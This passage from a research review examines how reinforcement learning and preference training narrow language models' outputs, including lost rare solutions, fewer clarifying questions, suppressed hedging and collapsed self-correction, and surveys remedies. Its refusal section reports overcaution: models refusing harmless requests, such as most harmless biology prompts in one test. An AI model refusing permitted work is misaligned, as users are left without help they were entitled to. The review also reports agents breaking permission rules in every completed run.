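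Zhou also ran some alternatives once each. A KL penalty on every problem reduced the boundary loss to 18 points but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%. Leaving the protected problems out of training still led to a loss of 12 points, so avoiding bad updates on those problems wasn't enough to prevent the loss, and the pull towards the base model seems to have helped. That pull has to start early, because a penalty computed from the policy's own answers can't bring back a solution the policy no longer produces.

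### Training for too long

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that much of the damage happens after training has stopped being useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of the same model, for 20 passes (*epochs*) through about 7,500 problems. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, so a developer watching the training reward would have seen steady progress.

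Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, its pass@256 is within a trillionth of 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also make the model favour a few solutions more strongly, which harms its performance on other problems. By the end of training, problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

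Yuan and colleagues therefore propose *Bayesian boundary gating*, which weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@k from a small rise in its success rate. In their main setting, a problem with no correct answers among eight counts about three times as much as one with a single correct answer, and nine times as much as one with two. The method skips problems with four or more. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5% and raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%. GRPO raised pass@1 further, to 39.6%.

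Stopping training early achieved much of the same benefit. A simpler method scored 73.7% at pass@256 on OlympiadBench after 20 epochs, but 77.4% when Yuan and colleagues stopped it after five, though its pass@1 was then about two points lower. They ran each method only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train the model to maximise pass@k directly.

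### How many inversions are real

Some published inversions may be noise. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compared nine public RLVR models with their base models and looked for clear evidence of both a gain at small k and a loss at large k. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer did once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

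Length limits can also hide an inversion, because base models often write longer answers than trained ones and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The base model for DeepScaleR-1.5B hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens on 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR-1.5B itself, and there was no inversion. When Yang raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, the base model could finish most of its answers and a clear inversion appeared.

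Yang then used the higher limit to test four trained models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters ended about two percentage points below their base model. Two with seven billion parameters showed no clear loss, so inversion doesn't always happen.

A two-point loss can be the net result of larger gains and losses. DeepScaleR-1.5B failed on 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and solved 12 that the base model hadn't. The base model's success rate also doesn't fully determine which problems a trained model stops solving. The base model solved two problems from a 2024 competition on 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them on 105 attempts and the other on none. Both problems were in the "reachable" group by Zhou's thresholds, so success on them should have become more reliable.

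Yang explains the losses partly by how the base model's wrong answers are distributed. A correct solution can win out during training if the wrong answers are spread over many different errors, but if most of them repeat one plausible error, training may strengthen that error instead. On the lost problems, more than half of the trained models' answers were the same wrong answer. Yang found no correct answers that the checker had marked wrong, and over 99% of the answers ended normally, so neither grading errors nor length limits explain these losses.

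Public models differ in their data, training time and methods, so Yang also trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096 attempts. Changing the group size or weakening the KL penalty made little difference. A fifth version, trained to imitate written solutions (off-policy data), solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts. All these differences are below 1% of the problems, and the GRPO versions' shortfall at 4,096 attempts was within the margin of error.

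### Entropy collapse

In Yang's experiment, GRPO also reduced the average number of distinct final answers per problem from 18 to about 4. Such a loss of variety often comes with *entropy collapse*, in which the model concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer next tokens. Rewarding an answer makes it more likely, so the next batch contains fewer alternatives to reward, and variety keeps shrinking.

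Verma (2026) reports a small independent observation in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on the author's own training runs. As a model learned to answer questions with a search tool, its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two words, the probability of the likelier word would have risen from about 95% to about 99%. The sampled answers became more alike, and learning stalled.

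In a separate run on mathematics, Verma found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop in pass@64 was from 20 to 19 solved problems out of 30, which could easily be chance.

Low entropy doesn't always mean harm. In another of Verma's runs, scores on held-out problems kept improving as entropy fell. When a policy's usual method is correct, training should make the policy use it more often. Entropy is also an average over many tokens, so it can't show which solutions have become rare.

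### Does RLVR add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely, as Yue and colleagues concluded, or also adds new ones. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proved a version of the first view. In Liu's model, the policy gives each solution method a probability that is the same for every problem. Suppose it uses algebra 70% of the time and draws a diagram 30% of the time, and some problems can be solved only with a diagram. Because the probabilities sum to one, training that raises algebra to 90% lowers diagrams to 10%, and success on those problems falls by two thirds. Liu proved that if each method is the only one that works on some problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

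The theorem has exceptions. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, the policy can move towards it without lowering its success rate on any problem. If each problem had its own parameters and training used exact gradients, no problem's success rate would fall.

Liu also assumes that training can change how often the model uses each method but not how often that method succeeds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RLVR creates new abilities by making each step more reliable. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts.

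Wang and colleagues tested this idea on invented systems of algebra, which the models couldn't have memorised. They trained the models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The trained models solved some problems that had previously seemed out of reach. Success on long problems correlated with the product of the success rates for the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96). But some skills got worse, including some of the single operations the models had practised.

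Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts would probably fail 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues would classify the problem as unsolvable for it. But it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so someone who tests it that many times would say it already had the ability. The rise to 17% matters to a user who asks once, whichever definition is used.

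Yuan and colleagues also looked for new abilities in ordinary RLVR training. The base model had failed on 265 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once, and after 20 epochs it solved 38. By then, it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. A problem with a 0.3% success rate both before and after training has a 46% chance of yielding no correct answer in 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of yielding at least one in the next 256. Some problems would therefore look newly solved even if training had changed nothing. Chance alone should produce about as many apparent gains as losses, so the 38 gains could be mostly chance, but most of the 152 losses must be real. Of the lost problems, 32 had at least five correct answers before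 training, while only three of the gained problems had that many afterward.

In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems for which none of the eight sampled answers was correct. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no gradient from rewards when all eight answers are wrong, but their method still penalises each one. This pushes probability towards other answers, including rare correct ones. RLVR can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, though the result doesn't show that the model learned a new skill.

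Some researchers, including the developers of ProRL-1.5B, think RLVR needs longer training and more varied tasks before new abilities appear. But ProRL-1.5B was one of the two models with a clear inversion in Yang's test on competition problems. All the models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading systems, so the results may not apply to those systems.

### Gone, or rarer than anyone sampled?

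After n attempts without a success, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, a 95% upper limit known as the *rule of three*. For 256 attempts, the limit is 1.2%. A solution that the model produces on 0.1% of attempts will usually not appear in 256 attempts, but it has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 4,096. If its rate were 0.001%, that chance would be only 4%.

Yang sampled 4,352 answers to each of 22 problems that ProRL-1.5B had seemed no longer able to solve in an earlier test. Nine of the problems had at least one correct answer, so their solutions had only become rare. The other 13 had none, which puts the success rate on each below about 0.07%.

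A solution can also seem to have disappeared because of how researchers sample answers. In their main tests, Zhou, Yuan and Yang all used settings that favour likely tokens and exclude the least likely ones, which together have up to 5% of the probability at each step. A solution that depends on an excluded token can't appear, even if the model still gives it some probability. Yang sampled 2,048 of the 4,352 answers without this cut-off, so the cut-off can't fully explain why 13 problems remained unsolved.

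Researchers could avoid sampling the trained model altogether. They would take correct solutions that the base model wrote and compute how probable each one is under both models. Then

new success rate = base success rate × average of (new probability / base probability),

where the average covers the base model's correct solutions. This is the same weighting that lets a lender test a new rule on old loans. If the base model solved a problem on 4% of attempts and its solutions are now on average a thousand times less likely, the new success rate is 0.004%. For long solutions the ratios vary enormously, so a few can dominate the average. The estimate also tends to miss correct solutions that the base model almost never writes.

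Yang tested whether ProRL-1.5B could finish a correct solution if given the start of one. The openings came from its base model's correct solutions to nine problems that ProRL-1.5B still failed. With openings of up to 128 tokens, no attempt succeeded. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, 17% did. In some attempts the model wrote out the decisive step correctly and then returned to its usual wrong answer. Che and colleagues' models, by contrast, had answered correctly as soon as the researchers fixed the first symbol. On Yang's mathematics problems, training had changed much more than the first step, so a correct start was rarely enough to recover the solution.

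## Clarifying questions, self-correction and refusals in trained language models

In the mathematics experiments, the checker recognised a rare correct solution whenever one appeared. Ordinary conversation has no such checker, so people depend partly on the chatbot to reveal mistakes by asking what they meant, admitting that it is unsure or revising an answer. If training suppresses these behaviours, other errors become harder to notice.

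As before, the remedy depends on whether raters disliked the behaviour or never saw it.

### What preference training did to questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies *grounding acts*, which speakers use to make sure they understand each other, including clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The researchers took 300 conversations in which one person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's messages from the same conversation history. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human supporters' messages included a follow-up question, compared with 11% of GPT-3.5's. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

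To look for a cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, first on example conversations and then on comparisons between answers. During the second stage, the correlation between training steps and agreement with the human speakers averaged −0.79. Agreement means using a grounding act at the same points in the conversation as the person did, so this doesn't show that grounding acts became rarer. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The change in clarifying questions is within the margin of error, and so is the overall drop in agreement for each type of act. The strong correlation across ten checkpoints of one run shows that agreement declined steadily, but the decline may still be small.

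The evidence for a loss is slightly stronger in a set of seven-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. In these models, the frequency of grounding acts fell by an average of 7% under one training method and 12% under another.

Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Mistral's second stage, for a bias against asking questions. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones, so about 43% of the answers with a question were preferred. AI models rather than people made these judgements, and the search counted any question, including offers of further help. The result shows a mild penalty in one synthetic dataset and is weak evidence about human raters.

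### What human raters saw

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the two answers in some pairs differ in that feature. Their program finds features that often distinguish the two answers in a pair, then estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. The table shows some results for HH-RLHF (an early Anthropic dataset), votes on Reddit replies, and LMArena (a website where visitors compare two models' answers).

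| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
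| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

HH-RLHF raters often compared clarifying questions with direct advice, and they mildly preferred the advice. For this dataset at least, the evidence supports the conjecture by Zhang and colleagues that raters see such questions and dislike them. But these are correlations, and they don't show whether the questions were needed. If a question was unnecessary, the rater was right to prefer a good answer.

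Even a preference this mild can nearly eliminate clarifying questions if training applies it over many rounds, as in the earlier example of training on comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the remedy their conjecture suggests. They let simulated users reply to each clarifying question, then judged the question by whether the model's next answer matched what the user had meant. Three small models trained on these judgements scored 4–5 points higher than models trained on ordinary judgements, on a 100-point measure of how well their answers matched the ones users intended. So judging questions too early was part of the problem, at least with simulated users. But the researchers had first used examples from GPT-4 to teach the models to ask, so the experiment can't show whether better judgements would help a model that never asks.

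### How often newer models ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) examined conversations with OpenAI models, including the ones behind Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6% of theirs, so the paper reports that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify. But this compares assistants with users, and in another dataset, where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The chatbots differed more clearly from these human assistants in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which they did in 45% of turns, compared with 5%.

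The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening requests. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked the right kind of question in only 2% of the cases that called for one. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the other cases. The researchers then used a second program to predict when a question was needed and add an instruction to ask one. With this help, a Llama model with eight billion parameters reached an overall accuracy of 54%, while the unaided models averaged 23%. The comparison overstates the method's benefit because a similar program had selected the test requests. Still, it shows that the Llama model could ask questions that it rarely asked without an instruction.

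Newer models ask more often in some tests. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with key information missing and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash in none of 100. By the rule of three, Gemini's true rate on these tasks was probably below 3%.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that assemble a model's context and carry out its actions. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six versions with unclear or missing information, and the study included 20,160 runs in total. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 27% of runs in one harness and in 9–11% in the other three. Average rates varied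 about twice as much between harnesses as between models. A product may therefore rarely ask questions for reasons other than its model's training.

Huang and colleagues report that agents rarely asked questions when a rule about permitted actions was unclear or missing. They asked least in these cases, even though a question might have prevented a violation. When the rule was missing, agents still completed 77.5% of runs, but they broke the rule in every completed run. Some of this silence is understandable, since an agent can hardly ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in only 12.5% of runs. The researchers estimate that full answers to the questions agents asked would have raised this to 36.6%.

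None of these tests compares the same model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether training made the models ask fewer questions. They also can't show whether the models' raters disliked questions or never saw them.

### Penalties for expressing doubt

The evidence that feedback penalises a behaviour is stronger for expressing doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers without changing their content. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

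All five reward models also tended to score a wrong answer higher without the phrase. A policy trained on these scores would therefore usually gain by sounding certain, whether or not it was right. Fein and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they didn't measure how strongly a policy would learn to sound certain.

Removing one direction, associated with hedging, from each reward model's internal state reduced the penalty on hedged answers. Average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The reward models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. So they contained some information about when doubt was appropriate, but the general penalty had hidden it.

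Human raters have also penalised doubt. In the data that Movva and colleagues analysed, HH-RLHF answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost 14 points, and definitive answers on Reddit gained eight. The raters did see uncertain answers, but the HH-RLHF figure covers both honest doubt and evasion, and they had good reason to dislike evasion. In Community Alignment, a more recent dataset, answers that depended on the user's preferences and circumstances did about as well as firm recommendations.

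Current models still express doubt, but often not where it is needed. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. They also attempted 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail. They noted the gap or stated an assumption in only 27 of these answers, and 52% of the 471 were wrong.

Raters may also mark down expressions of doubt because the hedges are badly placed. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers and the effects were not statistically significant. If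 raters mostly see hedges placed this way, they may reasonably find them unhelpful. But training that simply removes hedges also removes the examples a model could use to learn to place them better.

### Second attempts that copy the first

Training can also suppress self-correction without a rater. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a model that answers a problem and then gets a second attempt. Simple training tends to make the second attempt repeat the first, which the paper calls *behaviour collapse*. Supervised training on examples of corrections also led to collapse.

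Accurate rewards may not prevent a model from learning to stop revising its answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right at first, and its revisions then fix five wrong answers but make six right answers wrong. It would score 59 after revising, one less than if it had repeated every first answer. Training that treats all revisions alike will discourage revision, even though the model could score 65 by learning which answers to change.

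The paper's method, SCoRe, first rewards good second attempts while a strict KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. The model can't raise its score much by improving its first answers, so it has to improve its second ones. Training on both attempts then starts from a model that is less likely to repeat its first answer. SCoRe addresses the shortage of useful revisions without changing the standard for a correct answer.

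Gandhi and colleagues found in 2025 that models with certain reasoning habits, such as backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another), gain more from later training. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

Cook and colleagues applied this idea to questions. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that had the answer. The reward depended on whether the conversation reached a correct solution. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one version on dialogues in which they had replaced some of the model's wrong attempts with useful questions. That version kept asking questions throughout reinforcement learning. A version trained without these examples was slow to learn to ask questions.

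No rater had marked the questions down, so rarity probably explains much of the slow start. Discounting may also have contributed, because the training gave less weight to rewards that came later in a conversation. On a separate test that revealed information bit by bit, the model that had started with questions was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification as before training.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) reports a similar benefit for problems that lack a necessary premise. Models that started with examples of suitable responses learned faster and reached a higher final score with the same amount of training. The examples alone brought an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to a score of only 23 on the paper's test, and reinforcement learning raised this to 52.

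### Refusals that users can see

A needless refusal is easier to notice than a missing clarifying question, because it leaves the user without the help they asked for. On LMArena, a visitor may also see the refusal next to another model's answer. That answer is a form of off-policy data, since it supplies the behaviour the refusing model lacks. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena visitors penalised refusals by 31 points.

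Those votes need checking before they can safely serve as corrections. Visitors often voted for toxic answers over refusals, while HH-RLHF raters preferred refusals of violent and illegal requests. Developers who combine the two datasets may therefore give a reward model contradictory feedback on the same behaviour.

Needless refusals have fallen in some model families and risen in others. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 open models with prompts that assigned them a persona from a particular social group. Refusals fell to almost zero in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, but the newer Gemma models refused more often than older ones.

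Among more recent models, the refusal rate depends heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models refused at most 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On FalseReject, a newer set, they refused between 15% and 45%, depending on the model.

The difference could mean that developers used older test sets, or similar prompts, to find and correct needless refusals, perhaps by having people or other models write the missing answers. But the newer sets may just be harder. These tests measure finished models, so they can't show which change in training lowered the rates, or whether the correction extends beyond familiar kinds of request.

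A model can refuse often in a narrow field even when its refusal rates on general tests are low. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 92% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, with five trials each, so they may not represent biology requests in general.

Retraining the model can't fix every needless refusal, because some requests never reach it. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, a separate classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. The test sets' creators had labelled 517 of the blocked prompts harmless. Because the model never received these prompts, a developer can only find out whether it would have answered them safely by letting some past the classifier in a controlled test.

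## Tests of remedies for language models

Developers can try to preserve a behaviour during training, show it to raters when they collect judgements, or check after training whether it has disappeared. Researchers have tested remedies of all three kinds, mostly on small models. Nearly all of these tests measure overall accuracy or variety, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a particular good behaviour, such as asking clarifying questions, would persist.

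### A bonus for rare answers

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong an exploration bonus must be to stop a policy from collapsing onto one answer. They studied *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on problems without telling it the correct answers. The model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already preferred. If the most common answer is wrong, the model can stop producing the correct one.

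The bonus adds

c × ln(G / number of samples with the same answer)

to each sample's reward, where G is the group size and c sets the strength. Suppose a policy has nearly collapsed, and a group of 16 contains 15 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. Each copy of the leading answer gets 1 + c × ln(16/15), and the other answer gets c × ln 16. The rare answer scores higher when c × ln 15 is above 1, so c must exceed 1/ln(G − 1), which is about 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.51 for groups of eight.

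This assumes that developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The division then rescales the whole difference between the two answers and can't change which one is ahead. If developers add the bonus after the division, it has to outweigh a reward gap that the division has enlarged. In the group above, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24, so a gap of 1 becomes 4.1, and c must exceed 1.5 to undo the near-collapse. Keeping a varied policy from narrowing takes a smaller c, about 0.94 for free-form answers. Across group sizes, the c needed to prevent narrowing is two to three times as large when developers add the bonus after the division as when they add it before. GRPO's usual KL penalty also enters after the division, so its effective strength changes as the policy narrows.

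Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 128 problems and groups of eight. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66–79% of the problems included in this measure. Adding a bonus with c = 0.6 before the division kept this share below 2%, while adding it after the division left the share at 62–77%.

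The bonus also raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0%, so many more problems still had at least one correct answer among 32 samples. The table shows how much this helped users who take a single answer and users who have a separate reward model choose among 32.

| | Before training | Trained without bonus | Trained with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer (pass@1) | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
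| Accuracy of the answer chosen from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. When the reward model chose the answer, the untrained model did best, so the bonus only reduced the damage from training on these deliberately difficult problems.

A bonus of this kind can't overturn a wrong majority by itself, because it treats all answers alike. Hwang and Hwang proved that with such a bonus, training on a single problem with its own parameters preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. If a wrong answer leads the correct one by 60% to 30%, the bonus may keep the correct one in the samples, but a checker or a rater has to identify it as correct.

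The bonus can sometimes reverse a collapse. In a test where the model chose one of ten letters, a strong enough bonus restored variety to a collapsed policy. However, the rare letters still appeared in the samples, and a bonus cannot be added to an answer that never appears. None of the free-form runs started from a collapsed model, so they did not test whether the bonus can reverse a collapse in that setting.

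### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, apply inverse-probability weighting to training by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. A common answer gets more updates because the policy samples it more often, and the division cancels this effect. When the division uses exact probabilities, the policy can settle at a point where each answer's probability is proportional to its reward.

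Suppose a reward model scores an immediate answer 0.6 and wrongly scores a clarifying question 0.4. A policy that chooses responses in proportion to their scores asks 40% of the time, so raters see plenty of questions and can correct the score. If they raise it to the true value of 0.7, the policy asks 54% of the time and satisfies about 65% of users, whereas always asking would satisfy 70%. In principle, this shortfall disappears when a checker scores wrong answers 0, because the policy then never produces them.

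Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known set of valid answers and measured what share of these the trained model could still produce. The share was 44% on causal puzzles, compared with 16% for GRPO, 90% compared with 32% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 61% compared with 9.5% on logical rules. GRPO had a KL penalty in these runs, which evidently did not preserve much variety. The result on the causal puzzles varied between 18% and 44% depending on the group size and on a cap on the largest rewards, with no clear pattern, so a developer would have to tune both.

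The program also has to estimate each answer's probability from the group itself. In a group of 16, an answer that appears once gets an estimated probability of 1/16, even if its true probability is one in a million. Below about 1/16, the average push therefore shrinks along with the probability, as it does in ordinary GRPO. The method can keep an answer from being lost but can't bring back one the model never samples. It also requires a program that can detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for molecules and much harder for conversations.

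Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, and that bonuses and KL penalties only work against it. Hwang and Hwang agree that a weak bonus fails, but find that above a certain strength only varied policies are stable. A sufficiently strong bonus changes what training maximises, so "inevitable" is too strong for training that includes one.

### Pulling back after mistakes

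When training makes a wrong token less likely, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to redirect it in *Anchored Policy Optimization*. After an error, their method also raises the combined probability of the eight tokens to which the reference model (the model before reinforcement learning) gave the highest probability at that point, excluding the penalised token. The method doesn't do this after correct answers, so the policy can still become more confident in them. It reads the probabilities directly, so the policy doesn't have to sample the tokens first.

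The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is pass@1 and the second is the success rate over 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% / 71.9% | 27.7% / 77.0% | 18.8% / 55.1% |
| GRPO | 42.7% / 70.6% | 48.7% / 76.6% | 25.1% / 43.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8% / 72.9% | 44.5% / 75.1% | 22.0% / 47.0% |
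| Anchored method | 43.6% / 73.4% | 50.7% / 78.1% | 25.5% / 47.1% |

Unlike the rare-answer bonus, anchoring didn't lower accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1). But it recovered only about three of the 11 points that Llama lost under GRPO, and Llama was the only model here that lost much. A KL penalty recovered about as much but lowered pass@1. The gains on the two Qwen models are small, and on the smallest benchmarks they often amount to a single problem.

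Like Zhou's per-problem anchoring, this method depends on the reference model already favouring the good answer. Wang and colleagues checked this with known correct solutions and found that the next token was among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's eight most probable tokens 97.5% of the time. At that rate, a 100-token solution would still contain two or three tokens outside the top eight. The pull on each token is also proportional to the token's current probability, so it is weakest when a behaviour has almost disappeared.

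Another method changes which answers the policy samples. In *EEPO* (2025), a temporary copy of the model writes four answers to a problem. One training step then makes those answers less likely, and the altered copy writes four more. The original policy learns from all eight. *EEPO* does this only when the model's entropy is low.

| Average accuracy | GRPO | GRPO with stronger entropy bonus | Sample, forget, sample again |
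|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7% | 35.9% | 38.3% |

Training with the method took about as long as with GRPO, whereas raising the sampling temperature made training roughly 30% slower because the answers became longer. Most of the gain on Qwen2.5-3B came from one benchmark of 40 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method moves the model away from its usual answers without aiming at any particular alternative. This may help keep a second-best approach in use, but one small step probably won't produce a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion.

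### Choosing which answers raters see

Researchers have looked for pairs of answers that would improve the reward model more than random pairs from the policy. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes a method that tracks how uncertain the reward model is about each answer. It applies Thompson sampling twice to pick a pair, choosing answers according to their chance of being the best. An answer with a low but uncertain score can therefore still be shown to raters. The method needed far fewer comparisons than random selection.

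*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) builds optimism into the policy's training by adding one term to a method that trains directly on comparisons. It includes a proof that the number of comparisons needed stays manageable under certain conditions.

However, bonuses for optimism are easy to design badly. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) studied related bonuses that reward the policy for trying uncertain answers. They proved that with the usual KL penalty, these bonuses make no difference to which policies training can produce. With several other penalties, the bonuses favour answers that the reference model already gives often, which is the opposite of their intended effect. Li and colleagues propose a corrected bonus that favours answers the reference model rarely gives, and it did better than the earlier ones in their tests.

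Even the corrected bonus may fail to encourage a behaviour that the policy has stopped producing, because it uses the reference model as a stand-in for what raters have already seen. If the reference model asked clarifying questions 5% of the time and the current policy never does, the bonus does not particularly favour questions. Li and colleagues note that developers could use intermediate versions of the policy as the stand-in.

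*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports the largest reduction in the number of comparisons needed. For each prompt, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks predicted which answer in each possible pair a rater would prefer, and the program chose the pair on which they disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the resulting model matched one trained the standard way on 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the raters. Some of the reduction came from updating the policy after every batch, which the standard method didn't do.

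If a behaviour appears once in a thousand answers, a sample of 16 will almost always lack it, so choosing well among those 16 doesn't help. Asghari and colleagues also drew each token from the five most likely, so a question could not appear unless its first word was among those five. They added a small positive amount to every training signal, which stopped performance from crashing later in training. This makes updates more committal in Chung and colleagues' sense, so it could speed up the loss of rare answers, but they did not measure this.

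### Answers from other models

Other models can supply answers that the current policy no longer writes. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and compared ways of choosing two answers to be judged. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the results.

| How the program chose the pair | Average gain on four benchmarks |
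|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 points |
| One probably good answer, one probably bad | 12.7 points |

Double Thompson sampling, which had done well in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, did worse than chance here. It tended to pick two strong answers, and the model learned little from the small difference between them. It performed much better with two other training algorithms, though only with large datasets, so the ranking of methods depends partly on how developers use the comparisons. The best methods needed about a sixth as many judgements as standard datasets. A language model made those judgements, so the savings with human raters may differ.

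Pairing a probably good answer with a probably bad one could also reveal when the reward model underrates an answer. If the model wrongly scores clarifying questions low, the program may select one as the bad answer, and the judge can then prefer it. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test this case.

The method's main drawback is the computing it requires, since 28 of every 30 answers go unused. It also requires some other model that still shows the behaviour. If 30 models each produced a needed question only 2% of the time, as on RIFTS, and did so independently, the pool would contain at least one suitable question for about 45% of the prompts that call for one. Models trained on similar data probably behave alike, so the real share would be lower.

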